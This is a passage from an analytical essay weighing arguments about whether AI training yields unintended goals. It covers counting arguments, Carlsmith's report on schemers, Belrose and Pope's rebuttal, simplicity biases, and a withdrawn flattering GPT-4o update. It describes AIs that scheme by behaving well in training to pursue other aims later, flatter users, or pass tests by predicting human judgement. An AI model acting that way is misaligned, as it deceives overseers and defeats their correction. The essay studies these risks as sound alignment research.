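Capability also has the advantage of lowering almost any training loss. If a developer means to train a model on weather records but loads the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model will still become more knowledgeable. A mistake in data meant to teach values has no such benefit.

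Developers can correct flattery by testing a model, noticing the fault and training it again, but this works only for faults that people can recognise, and only while they still control the training. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. A human simulator in the vault would pass such tests because it gives the answers that people would believe to be true.

A more ambitious answer is that an AI could have the goal of doing what people intended. A mistake about their intentions would then be a false belief, which evidence could correct like any other. Defenders of the asymmetry reply that developers would first have to give the AI this goal accurately, using the same unreliable labels. That is true, but developers would then have only one goal to get right, and once they had done so, greater capability would help instead of being neutral.

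The contrast is also less sharp for beliefs than the bridge example suggests. Feedback from the world corrects a false belief only if the belief leads to a wrong prediction or a failed plan. It can't settle a choice between observationally equivalent theories, and it may be slow to correct a mistake that does no immediate harm, like Opus 4.7's false theory of what a click did. Such feedback reliably improves forecasts, but a wrong latent theory that performs as well as the right one is as hard to correct as a wrong goal that does the same.

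### Counting the systems that would pass

Some writers argue that unintended goals are likely because there are so many possible ones. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was ...*, a page in the online resources for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might have acquired a preference for smooth arm movements, for approving looks or for bright colours. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour once the AI was much smarter or in a different environment.

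Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out a similar argument about "schemers", AIs that behave well in training so that they can pursue other aims later. A schemer can do well in training with almost any long-term goal, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific one. So there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

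Belrose and Pope (2024) parody this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Far more networks fit their training data and fail on everything else than generalise, so by the same reasoning training should almost always produce failures. They apply this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, which leaves about 10^430,096,561 functions that fit all the examples. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the remaining sums right, yet trained networks do generalise to new sums.

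Training can also produce networks that do well on the training data and badly on other data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained such networks, and their parameters were often close to those that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" makes every event 50% likely. Wolpert's even weighting of worlds has the same flaw. The parody succeeds against any argument that simply counts functions, and such counts mislead because of the measured preference for simple functions.

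Defenders of counting arguments reply that one should count programs or parameter settings instead. This already favours simplicity, because more settings produce a simple function than a complex one. Suppose an AI with the intended goal needs 20 particular bits to specify that goal, while a schemer works with any values of those bits. There are then about a million schemers for every AI with the intended goal. The parody about networks that memorise no longer applies, because those networks need many particular bits and so are rare on this count.

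But scheming needs machinery too. If it takes 30 particular bits to work out when to behave well and when to stop, AIs with the intended goal outnumber schemers by about 1,000 to 1. Defenders can answer that a very capable AI would have the planning ability anyway, so scheming would need few extra bits. But deception also takes extra computation each time, which matters if training favours fast solutions as well as short ones. Belrose and Pope add that networks prefer functions whose output changes gradually, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a large model, so the improved argument is valid in form but we can't draw a particular conclusion from it.

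Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has a goal separate from its behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Small black dots near the frog are usually flies, so natural selection cannot distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at dots. Belrose and Pope deny that there is a precise fact about which of the two the frog aims at, and say that selection only has to produce frogs that behave suitably in the situations they are likely to meet. This removes the puzzle about what the frog really wants but leaves open what it will do when black pellets roll past. The dispute about AI concerns behaviour in unfamiliar situations of that kind.

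They also claim that deep learning must be biased towards generalising as people want, since it would otherwise have no commercial value. Critics object that this is like saying the laws of ballistics favour the targets gunners want to hit. Engineers have learned through trial and error which data produce the behaviour they want, just as gunners have learned to aim. That skill may not carry over to systems whose failures are hard to see.

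The claim about the barn is open to the same criticism as Carlsmith's, because it leaves out how training selects among the systems that would pass. If that selection were close to random, it would be hard to explain why image classifiers work, or why moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels was enough to change what agents pursued, since indefinitely many strange rules also fit those altered levels. The book's defenders respond that a bias towards simple functions helps only if the simplest function that fits the data is the intended one, and that nobody knows how to choose data for which this is true.

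The two sides agree that nobody has shown how to give a very powerful AI the intended goals, but they disagree about how predictable the outcome of training is. The book suggests that the same training could produce different preferences each time. Some evidence counts against this, such as Felix Draxler and colleagues' 2018 finding that separately trained networks are connected by paths through parameter space along which the loss stays low. But Ahuja and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random seed, and these did not all learn the same rule for forming questions. Training may therefore be predictable when the data strongly favour one rule and close to random when two rules are nearly tied.

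*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a reason for some optimism. If today's models already behave well because of a mix of strange drives, more powerful models might behave at least as well for equally strange reasons. This is a fair answer to the claim that alien motives must lead to disaster. Its weakness is that people can still check most of what today's models do, and answering honestly differs from predicting the human's judgement only where people can't check.
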